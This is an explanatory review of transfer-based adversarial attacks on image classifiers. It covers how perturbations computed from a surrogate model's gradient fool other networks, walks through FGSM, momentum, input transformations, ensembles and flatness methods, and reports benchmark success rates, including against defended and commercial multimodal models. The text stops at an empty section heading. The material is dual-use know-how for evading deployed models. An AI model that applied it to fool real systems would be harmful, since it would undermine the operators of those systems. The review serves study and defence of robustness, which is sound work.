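# Transferable adversarial attacks along a classifier's gradient, and why they carry over between models

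## What is a transfer attack?

A transfer attack makes a classifier, called the target model, err without access to its internals. The attacker takes a second classifier whose internals are accessible, called the surrogate model, and computes a small change to an input that makes the surrogate err. The attacker then submits the changed input to the target. Surprisingly often, the target errs too. The change is called a perturbation, and the changed input is an adversarial example. A perturbation transfers when it was computed on the surrogate and also makes the target err. Some papers call the surrogate a "substitute" and the target a "victim" or "oracle".

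Transfer attacks are a practical worry because a company can keep its model's weights secret and still be open to them. The scientific question of why two networks with different weights share mistakes has turned out to be harder.

### Scores, gradients and boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image, the input is a list of pixel values. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neural network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to compute one score per class, then predicts the class with the highest score.

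Suppose a three-class network gives an image of a 4 the scores 3 for "4", 1 for "9" and 0 for "7". A final step called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, here about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss measures how badly this output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, or 0.17 here. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. An attack on a trained network changes the pixels instead of the weights. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input coordinate. If the entry for some pixel is 5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05.

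The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, which in the example is 3 − 1 = 2. If a perturbation moves those two scores to 1.8 and 2.0, the margin falls to −0.2 and the network misclassifies the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the decision boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. In a linear classifier, where each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the distance to this boundary is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. An image can therefore have a large margin and still lie very close to the boundary if the scores change steeply as the pixels change.

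An attack also needs a limit on its size, since anyone can change the prediction by drawing a different digit. Size is usually measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. A change of (0.03, −0.04, 0) to three pixels has an ℓ2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. The gap between the two norms can grow with the number of coordinates. If every one of 784 pixels shifts by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.1, but the ℓ2 norm is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An attack's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size it may use in the chosen norm. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, sets ε at 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so no colour value may move by more than 16 of the 255 steps in an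 ordinary digital image.

### What the attacker can reach

How an attacker gets a useful gradient depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its input gradient directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, acknowledges in its taxonomy of attacks that this is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

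Other attackers can only send inputs to the target and see its outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If the output is only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the target misclassifies and move along the decision boundary towards the original image. The main difficulty with both methods is keeping the number of queries low.

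In the remaining case, the transfer attack, the attacker has only a surrogate. In the strict form described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker does not interact with the target until submitting the finished adversarial example. Sources differ on what "black-box" means. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use it for an attacker who can observe only the target's outputs, while Wang and colleagues also apply it to transfer attackers, who need not observe anything.

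Real attacks mix the types. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) describes an attacker with "limited knowledge" who knows what kind of classifier the target is but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects fresh data from the same source, trains a surrogate and follows the surrogate's gradient. The paper recommends training the surrogate on the target's own labels wherever the attacker can get them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) builds an attack on that idea. For a digit classifier, the attacker starts with about ten images of each digit, asks the target to label them, trains a surrogate on the answers, and uses the surrogate's gradients to choose the next images to send. (NIST describes these queries as score-based,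 but the attack used only labels.) This counts as a transfer attack because the queries are used to build the surrogate, and the perturbation comes from the surrogate's gradient.

### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model picks one particular wrong class, called the target class. The two uses of "target" are unrelated. Targeted attacks are harder, and in their benchmark Wang and colleagues allow them 300 gradient steps, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

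The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the target class. Papers measure this differently. Wang and colleagues compare the target's prediction with the true label, while Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, count the inputs whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added. The two counts differ on images that the target misclassifies even without the perturbation. One of the classifiers that Papernot and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 92.17% on clean test images, so under the first count a perturbation of zero would have a success rate of nearly 8% unless the misclassified images were removed first. A low transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the target's error rate on clean images.

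### The puzzle

Deep networks cope well with random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them. The classifier still got about half of them right. But they could always find a change too small to notice that made a network misclassify an image. They then tested whether the same changes fooled other networks.

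For one of these experiments, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. The first two trained on the same half but had different layer sizes. The third had the same layer sizes as the first but trained on the other half. For each test image, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that made the first network err. These perturbations changed each pixel by an average of 0.062 (as a root mean square). By construction, the first network misclassified all the perturbed images. The error rate on the same images was 26.2% for the network with different layer sizes and 5.9% for the network trained on the other half. Noise of about the same size gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, barely above the networks' ordinary error of roughly 2%.

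The 5.9% rate is low because a smallest-possible perturbation stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary, so it misses any second network whose boundary lies a little further out. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations to a size of 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Noise of that size still produced error rates below 3%.

Linear classifiers partly explain why an adversarial perturbation changes the score much more than random noise of the same size. Take a linear classifier with 784 inputs in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and let the attacker change each pixel by 0.1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the score moves by 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about √784 × 0.01 = 0.28. The ratio is 28, the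 square root of the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the adversarial half of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that many tiny changes, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the score, which grows with the number of dimensions even if no pixel changes more. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, found that random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the worst-case perturbation to change the label in a linear example with 2,500 inputs.

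Fawzi and colleagues then extended the square-root rule to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. For the ImageNet photographs they used, the factor is about 400. They also considered an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The perturbation must then be about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum, so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs one about 10 times the minimum. On four trained networks, the measured sizes were within about 10% of this prediction on average, which is good evidence that real boundaries are flat enough for the rule to hold.

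None of this explains transfer, and it makes transfer more surprising. If two networks had unrelated gradients, a perturbation along the first network's gradient would act like a random direction on the second and be far too weak to matter. The gradients must therefore be related, though not necessarily closely. In the linear case with 784 inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/28, or 0.036, with the target's gradient. A perturbation along a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.2 would still move the target's score more than five times as far as random noise of the same ℓ2 size. This cosine, called the gradient alignment, is the natural first thing to measure when one network's perturbations fool another.

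### From curiosity to practical attack

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Biggio's and Szegedy's groups independently introduced the use of gradients to attack a broad range of models, including neural networks. Szegedy's group had no firm explanation for their results, but suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

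A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points, because two networks would then rarely share one. They proposed that networks behave almost linearly around an image, so a broad region on the far side of the boundary is adversarial, and that different networks learn similar weights because they learn the same task. The paper also introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that made it possible to run such experiments with little computation.

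They tested the idea by checking whether different models make the same mistake. They computed perturbations on a deep network and gave the perturbed inputs to two shallow models, a linear one and one built from units that respond only near particular points in the input space. When the deep network and the linear model both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the other shallow model, the figure was 54.3%. These results fit the linear account, although the authors acknowledged that it did not explain all the shared mistakes.

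A later result counts against the strict form of this account. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, which means that they apply a single linear function within each small region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the path from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crosses more boundaries between these regions than a path in a random direction, and presented this as a refutation of the account. The result does refute the claim that an image and its adversarial version share one linear region. It is less strong as evidence against the weaker claim that the gradient at the image is a good guide to where the loss will rise, since the loss can keep rising along a path even if its slope changes many times.

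In 2016, researchers used transfer to attack systems they did not run. Papernot and colleagues fooled a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind with 84.24% of their adversarial examples, knowing only the labels it returned. A few months later, Papernot and colleagues did the same to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and showed that perturbations also transfer between quite different kinds of model, such as from logistic regression to decision trees. These results show that hiding a model's internals is weak protection. However, the researchers had created the hosted models themselves and then attacked them without using any knowledge of their internals, so the results don't show that anyone had broken into a commercial product.

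### Two meanings of "feature-based"

The literature on transfer uses the word "feature" in two senses, and a "feature-based" attack can be either of two unrelated things.

In the older sense, a feature is an input coordinate. Biggio and colleagues use the word this way for PDF files, where some coordinates can only increase because an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise call a single pixel value an input feature. Some coordinates carry information about the class and others do not. In MNIST, the pixels where a 4 and a 9 usually differ are signal-bearing coordinates for telling the two apart. A pixel in the extreme corner is close to a pure noise coordinate, though a trained network may well have put some weight on it. An attacker can compute the usual gradient perturbation and set it to zero on every noise coordinate, which leaves a signal-only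 perturbation. This restricts where the input may change. The restriction depends on the choice of coordinates, because a pattern spread thinly over many pixels may occupy a single coordinate when the image is represented by spatial frequencies.

The newer sense concerns internal features, which are neuron activations, or directions in a layer's activations, that respond to some pattern in the input. Szegedy and colleagues found one unit in an MNIST network that responded to a round lower stroke and another that responded to a diagonal one. They also found that random combinations of units responded to patterns just as recognisable, so the definition includes directions as well as single neurons. A feature-level attack picks such features in the surrogate and changes the image to disrupt them, instead of simply raising the surrogate's classification loss. Wang and colleagues class these methods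 under "advanced objective function" in their review. The methods differ in the quantity that the attacker tries to raise or lower, so they may still alter every pixel, including noise coordinates.

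## How is a perturbation built from a surrogate model's gradient?

An attacker with a surrogate model wants the change δ that raises the surrogate's loss the most without exceeding the perturbation budget ε. Finding the best δ exactly is hard, because a deep network's loss is a complicated function of many thousands of pixel values. Gradient attacks replace this function with a straight-line approximation around the image x:

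L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient at x, and g·δ is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ. The attacker cannot change L(x), so they choose δ to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. The best δ depends on the norm used to measure the budget.

### The best small change under each norm

Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget limits the length of δ to ε. The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best δ points along the gradient. This δ is ε·g/‖g‖₂, and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

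Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can change independently by up to ε. A coordinate raises the loss most when it changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The best δ is therefore ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, so changing one leaves less of the budget for the others. Each unit of budget used on coordinate i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the whole budget should go to the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|. Pixel values are bounded, so on a real image the attacker pushes the pixel with the largest |gᵢ| to its limit, then moves to the next largest.

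In all three cases, the loss rises by ε times the norm of the gradient, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

Take a two-class linear classifier whose margin is 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.7, and an input of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The margin is 0.8. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the gradient points along (−6, 3, −2). With ε = 0.1, the three perturbations are:

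| Norm | Perturbation | Fall in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.086, 0.043, −0.029) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Only the ℓ∞ perturbation changes the prediction, but the same ε allows a larger perturbation under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.17, and an ℓ2 perturbation of that length would lower the margin by 1.21.

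Suppose the target model has the weights (4, 2, 5). The first and third weights have the same signs as the surrogate's, but the second has the opposite sign. The surrogate's ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the target's margin by 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, whereas a perturbation computed on the target itself would lower it by 1.1. How much of the effect transfers between real networks depends on how closely their gradients align.

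The choice of norm also affects how the perturbation looks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) report in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks change all pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur, while ℓ1 attacks change a few pixels a lot, which looks like scattered grains of salt and pepper.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the ℓ∞ solution applied once:

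x_adv = x + ε·sign(g)

For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, the straight-line argument is exact, so no perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, even though, to a person, the perturbation did not resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7.

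A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class instead of the correct class. It subtracts the sign of the gradient because the attacker wants this loss to fall.

In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so one long step can overshoot. The iterated form, I-FGSM, divides the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T. At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and projects the result back into the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips any pixel more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. For the ℓ2 norm, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. On a linear classifier, the gradient never changes direction, so I-FGSM and FGSM produce the same perturbation.

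Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it usually starts from a random point within the budget and takes steps large enough for the projection to have an effect. Demontis and colleagues use a closely related method that chooses each step size by a line search and stops when the loss no longer rises, typically after about a hundred steps. They also run the attack from a second starting point, near an example of the opposite class, because a single run can get stuck on a poor local maximum.

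The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients. Wang and colleagues write its update as follows, where gₜ is now the running total after t steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁))

The factor μ sets how much of the old total remains. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives every step's gradient the same weight. This matters because the cross-entropy gradient is tiny while the surrogate is confident in the correct class and grows as the surrogate starts to misclassify the image. Momentum also keeps the perturbation moving in a persistent direction when the gradient briefly reverses. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is 3, then −1, then 3. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, then 2, then 5, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times.

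### Why precise steps can fit the wrong thing

I-FGSM is much better than FGSM at fooling the surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it fooled a ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. But it fooled each of the other twelve models and defences less often than FGSM did.

The usual explanation for why a perturbation fails to transfer is that it overfits the surrogate. An ordinary model overfits when it learns accidents of its training examples. A perturbation can do the same because the surrogate serves as its only training example and the target as its test. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a surrogate whose loss has many narrow peaks. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest peak, which may be missing from the loss of another classifier, even one of the same type trained on different data. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, so the attack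 is more likely to reach a broad rise that other models share.

Some peculiarities of a network's gradient are common to its whole family. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) measured the ratio of fine detail to coarse structure in each network's input gradient and found 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a vision transformer. An attacker who follows the ResNet gradient closely therefore puts much of the perturbation into fine texture, to which the transformer is less sensitive.

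Taking more steps can still improve transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reported that going from 10 to 50 steps raised success against undefended models by 6.9% on average, while success against defended models rose and then fell. Targeted attacks need more steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested one on six commercial models that take both images and text. Mean success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400. The number of steps seems to harm transfer less than taking every step along one model's raw gradient at a single point.

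### Averaging out the surrogate's peculiarities

The surrogate's gradient at a single point can be misleading, and averaging it over nearby points can correct this. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel's value x as x + 0.1·sin(100x). The loss rises over the pixel's whole range, but its slope at a point is 1 + 10·cos(100x), which varies between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at almost half of all points. Averaged over one period of the sine, a window about 0.063 wide, the slope is exactly 1. For an image, an attacker can compute gradients at many copies with randomly shifted pixel values and follow their mean. This is the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which the narrow peaks have largely disappeared.

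Variance tuning applies this idea at every step of MI-FGSM. In Wang and colleagues' version, it replaces the current gradient with the neighbourhood's mean gradient by adding the difference between the two.

The attacker can also change the image in ways that should not alter its class and compute gradients on the results. The diverse inputs method randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. The scale-invariant method averages gradients over several scaled copies, and Admix blends in a small amount of an image from another class. A pattern that works only when it lines up with particular filters in the surrogate will fail on most of these copies and mostly cancel in the average. A resizing step followed by the surrogate is also a slightly different classifier, so the attacker gets many related models from a single network.

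The translation-invariant method is designed to use shifted copies of the image, but to save time it blurs the gradient of one copy instead of computing a gradient for each. Blurring removes fine detail, which probably explains why, in the benchmark, the method did better than plain momentum against most defences but worse against several undefended networks.

An attacker can look for a flat maximum, a perturbed image around which the loss stays high, instead of smoothing the loss. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, a point on a broad plateau will probably still have a high loss, while a point on a sharp peak may not. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) introduced reverse adversarial perturbation, which looks for flat maxima by alternating two searches. The inner search finds the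 small change to the image that lowers the loss most, and the outer step then raises the loss at that changed image. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to another convolutional network, Inception-v3, the diverse inputs method stopped improving after 200 steps at under 2% success. With the inner search added, success was still rising slowly at 400 steps and reached 7.9%.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared attack methods by how sharply the surrogate's loss varied around their perturbed images. On two surrogates, the rank correlation between sharpness and transfer was between −0.87 and −1, so methods that reached flatter regions tended to transfer better. This association is very strong, but it can't show that flatness alone caused the better transfer, because the methods also differ in other ways. Flatness also doesn't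 help where the loss is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that the attacker needs a region where the loss is both flat and high, and that achieving both is difficult.

The most direct way to make a perturbation less specific to one surrogate is to attack several models at once, averaging their probabilities, scores or losses. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and an equally long model-specific part, and that the model-specific parts are orthogonal to the common part and to each other. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.71 with the common part. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates halves the length of the model-specific part and raises the cosine to 0.89.

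Real surrogates are less independent than this. In a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ensembles made by randomly altering one network tended to do worse than other ensembles, which they attributed to a lack of variety. Variety also takes more computation, since every model used at a step needs its own gradient. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) separates the number of models used at each step from the number used over the whole attack, so an attacker can draw a few models at a time from a large collection and limit the computation per step.

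*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines these remedies by looking for flat regions across many surrogates. It found that removing half the surrogates of one type barely changed the attack's success. But most of these methods compute more gradients per step than MI-FGSM. Averaging twenty gradients takes twenty times as much computation as using one, and Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report this extra computation.

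### Why the attacker should use the whole budget

Szegedy's group found that minimal perturbations, which are just large enough to make the surrogate err, transfer far better once enlarged. The three-coordinate example shows why. The surrogate's margin is 0.8 and its weight vector has length 7, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.8/7 = 0.114 just reaches its boundary. The target has weights (4, 2, 5) and also has a margin of 0.8 on this input. Along the surrogate's gradient, the target's margin falls by only 4 per unit of length, so the minimal perturbation leaves it at 0.34 and the target still classifies the input correctly. The target errs only once the perturbation is longer than 0.2. An attacker who uses a full budget of 0.25 brings the surrogate's margin to −0.95 and the target's to −0.2.

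Demontis and colleagues call this a maximum-confidence attack because it makes the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer. This requires a larger and possibly more visible change to the input. High confidence on the surrogate is not enough for transfer, since I-FGSM also achieves it but does not transfer reliably. The larger change helps only when it is in a direction that also changes the target's output.

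Another problem for targeted attacks is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the target class approaches 1, which leaves the attacker with little guidance. The logit attack avoids this by directly increasing the target class's logit (its score before softmax), which has no upper limit, over about 300 steps.

### Do these methods share one mechanism?

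Researchers designed most of these remedies by intuition. In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that the remedies all work by making the parts of a perturbation depend less on one another.

To measure this dependence, they divide the perturbation into regions, such as the cells of a 16-by-16 grid. Suppose region a alone raises the loss by 1, region b alone raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 3. The extra 1 is their interaction. A negative interaction means that the two regions together raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction also depends on which other regions are already perturbed, so the full definition averages over all combinations of those regions, using a method game theorists developed to divide a team's winnings among its members.

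The interactions depend on the number of steps because the loss is curved. Zhang and colleagues approximate the loss with a straight-line term plus a curved term, which depends on the Hessian H, the table of how fast each gradient entry changes as each coordinate moves. The interactions add up to δᵀHδ, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards along the perturbation δ. A single step of total size β multiplies every component of the gradient by β. Many tiny steps of the same total size multiply a component with curvature λ by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ. With β = 1, this factor is 1 for a component with no curvature and 3.2 for one with a curvature of 2. A multi-step attack therefore gives more weight to the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves upwards most, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its total interaction is at least as large as that of a single step.

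Zhang and colleagues explain why large interactions would hurt transfer by looking at the class the surrogate ranks second. If the surrogate classifies an image as "cat" and ranks "dog" a clear second, the attack will push the image towards "dog", which may do little to a target that ranks "horse" second. If the surrogate spreads its remaining probability more evenly, the attack mainly weakens "cat", which should work on both models. Zhang and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that more evenly spread predictions go with smaller interactions, but their link from even predictions to better transfer rests on this informal argument.

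They then argue that momentum, averaging over noisy copies, reverse adversarial perturbation and nine other methods all reduce interactions. The proofs ignore the sign and clipping operations, drop all terms above second order, and assume that the perturbation hardly changes which of the network's units are active. For some methods, including one that randomly switches off parts of the surrogate, the argument is a loose analogy with another method. Leaving out the sign operation is worrying because it gives a pixel with a tiny gradient the same step as one with a huge gradient.

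In tests on 50 ImageNet images and four networks, perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. Adding a penalty on interactions to the attack's objective gave better evidence, because it changes the supposed cause directly. The penalty raised the success rate of transfer from one convolutional network to another from 23.9% to 59.3% in the most favourable case. Perturbations built from the penalty alone, with no classification loss, still transferred moderately well. However, a penalty on interactions is a penalty on curvature in the second-order approximation, so these results may be evidence for the flat-maxima explanation in different terms.

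Later tests give the account little support. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the interaction penalty performed about the same as plain MI-FGSM, scoring 36.2% against 37.4% on Inception-v3 and 14.8% against 14.5% on a vision transformer. But the benchmark ran 10 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran 100 and, in most of their comparisons, scored each attack at its best step. Their large gains may depend on the longer run or on the choice of step.

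In *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) found that adversarial images with higher interactions when most of the image is visible transferred better if they came from ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but worse if they came from Swin-T, a transformer. This is not a direct replication, because they measured interactions between patches of the image, in their effect on the correct class's score, and they split only 50 images into two groups. But if smaller interactions were the general cause of transfer, the relationship should run the same way for both surrogates, however the two measures are related.

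*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) uses the account without testing it. It derives smaller interactions for its own attack and concludes that the attack will transfer better. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020), the first version of the theory, called the link between interactions and transfer only "partially proved", which is still a fair description for real networks. The curvature argument explains why many small steps fit one surrogate too closely, but nobody has shown that the twelve methods work because they reduce interactions.

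## How often do the perturbations fool other architectures and other training runs?

An attacker who starts from one ResNet-50 can fool a vision transformer on 7.5% or 90.6% of images, depending on the attack. Both figures come from the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings. The rate also depends on how the target differs from the surrogate. A different random start in training lowers it fairly little, but a different training method, architecture or dataset can eliminate most of the successes.

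### One surrogate and twelve targets

Every attack in the benchmark starts from the same 1,000 photographs, which match the classes of ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image classifiers. Untargeted attacks take ten steps, with a budget of 16/255. The standard models are the ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

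Five more targets have defences. One used adversarial training, meaning it learned from perturbed images. Another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation from the image before classifying it.

The table gives success rates in percent for six of the attacks. MEF, the maximin expected flatness attack, looks for flat regions of high loss. OPS adds up the gradients from several transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image.

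| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

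The five multi-step attacks fool the surrogate 99.3% to 99.9% of the time, but their success rates on ViT range from 7.5% to 90.6%. An attacker who can measure success only on the surrogate therefore learns almost nothing about how well each attack transfers.

Transforming the image is one of the most effective ways to improve on MI-FGSM, which averages 38.3% over all thirteen models. The diverse inputs method raises this average to 49.6%. Methods that distort different parts of the image in different ways do much better. Shuffling and rotating blocks gives 74.0%, and bending the image elastically gives 74.4%. OPS has the highest average, at 91.2%. The best gradient-based method, MEF, averages 77.5%, and the best feature-level attack averages 71.6%. An attacker can instead change the surrogate. Distribution-relevant attack (DRA) first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow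 those of the data distribution. It averages 86.4%, and its rate of 70.8% against the adversarially trained model is the highest of any attack.

These averages overstate how well the weaker attacks transfer because they include the surrogate. Without it, the average falls from 27.7% to 21.7% for I-FGSM, but only from 30.3% to 28.7% for FGSM.

Perturbations from ResNet-50 fool other convolutional networks more often than they fool transformers. With MI-FGSM, the mean rate is 49.6% on the other three convolutional networks and 22.8% on the four transformers. This gap disappears when the surrogate is a transformer. Wang and colleagues also ran attacks designed for transformers, using ViT as the surrogate, and one of them, token gradient regularisation, averages 68.9% on the four convolutional networks and 68.5% on the other three transformers. It fools VGG-16 on 80.3% of images, more often than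 any of those transformers. Some networks seem easier to fool whatever the surrogate, so a high rate between two models doesn't prove that they are alike.

### What the percentages include

Wang and colleagues compare predictions with the true labels, so their rates include ordinary errors on clean images. This matters most for the adversarially trained model. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all have rates of about 40% on it, although their rates on Inception-v3 range from 17.7% to 37.4%. The weakest untargeted attack on the adversarially trained model still has a rate of 38.4%.

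If a model's error rate hardly changes from one attack to another, most of it is probably ordinary error. The benchmark's tables don't include clean images, so the exact share is unknown. For a rough estimate, suppose the model misclassifies 38% of clean images and no perturbation ever corrects a mistake. MI-FGSM appears to fool the model on about 41% of images, but only 2.6 percentage points of that would come from the attack, or about 4% of the images that the model had classified correctly. MEF would fool it on about 15% of those images and OPS on about 37%.

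The model with randomised smoothing probably has a similar floor, at around 26%. On ViT, too, some of I-FGSM's 7.5% may be ordinary error.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted success rates are much lower than untargeted ones, even though the targeted attacks run for 300 steps. Ordinary errors hardly affect targeted rates, because a model that misclassifies a clean image will seldom predict the attacker's target class. The logit attack succeeds on 19.4% of images against Inception-v3 and 2.4% against ViT. The self-universality attack, which optimises the whole image together with a random crop of it, succeeds on every image against the surrogate, but on only 2.8% against Inception-v3 and 0.9% against ViT.

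The simplest ensemble attack, which averages several convolutional surrogates, fools ViT on 32.2% of images when it is untargeted. But the targeted version succeeds on 0.0% of images against ViT and less than 1% against each of the other transformers.

The Everywhere attack does better, reaching 44.5% on Inception-v3 and 23.0% on ViT. It assembles the surrogate's input from many small regions of the image, so that the perturbation covers every area a target model might rely on. Wang and colleagues call it the best of the transformation-based targeted attacks, but in their own table, Learn to Transform (L2T) scores much higher, with 79.4% and 41.5%, although it was not designed for targeted attacks. At each step, L2T searches for the combination of transformations that gives the most varied inputs.

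All but one of the targeted attacks succeed 0.3% of the time or less against the adversarially trained model. The exception is OPS, which succeeds 45.2% of the time, but only 19.7% of the time against the undefended VGG-16. It would be very surprising if a targeted attack worked more than twice as often on an adversarially trained model as on an undefended one. The OPS row may contain a mistake, such as counting untargeted errors as targeted successes, and someone should rerun it before relying on it.

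### Why published rankings mislead

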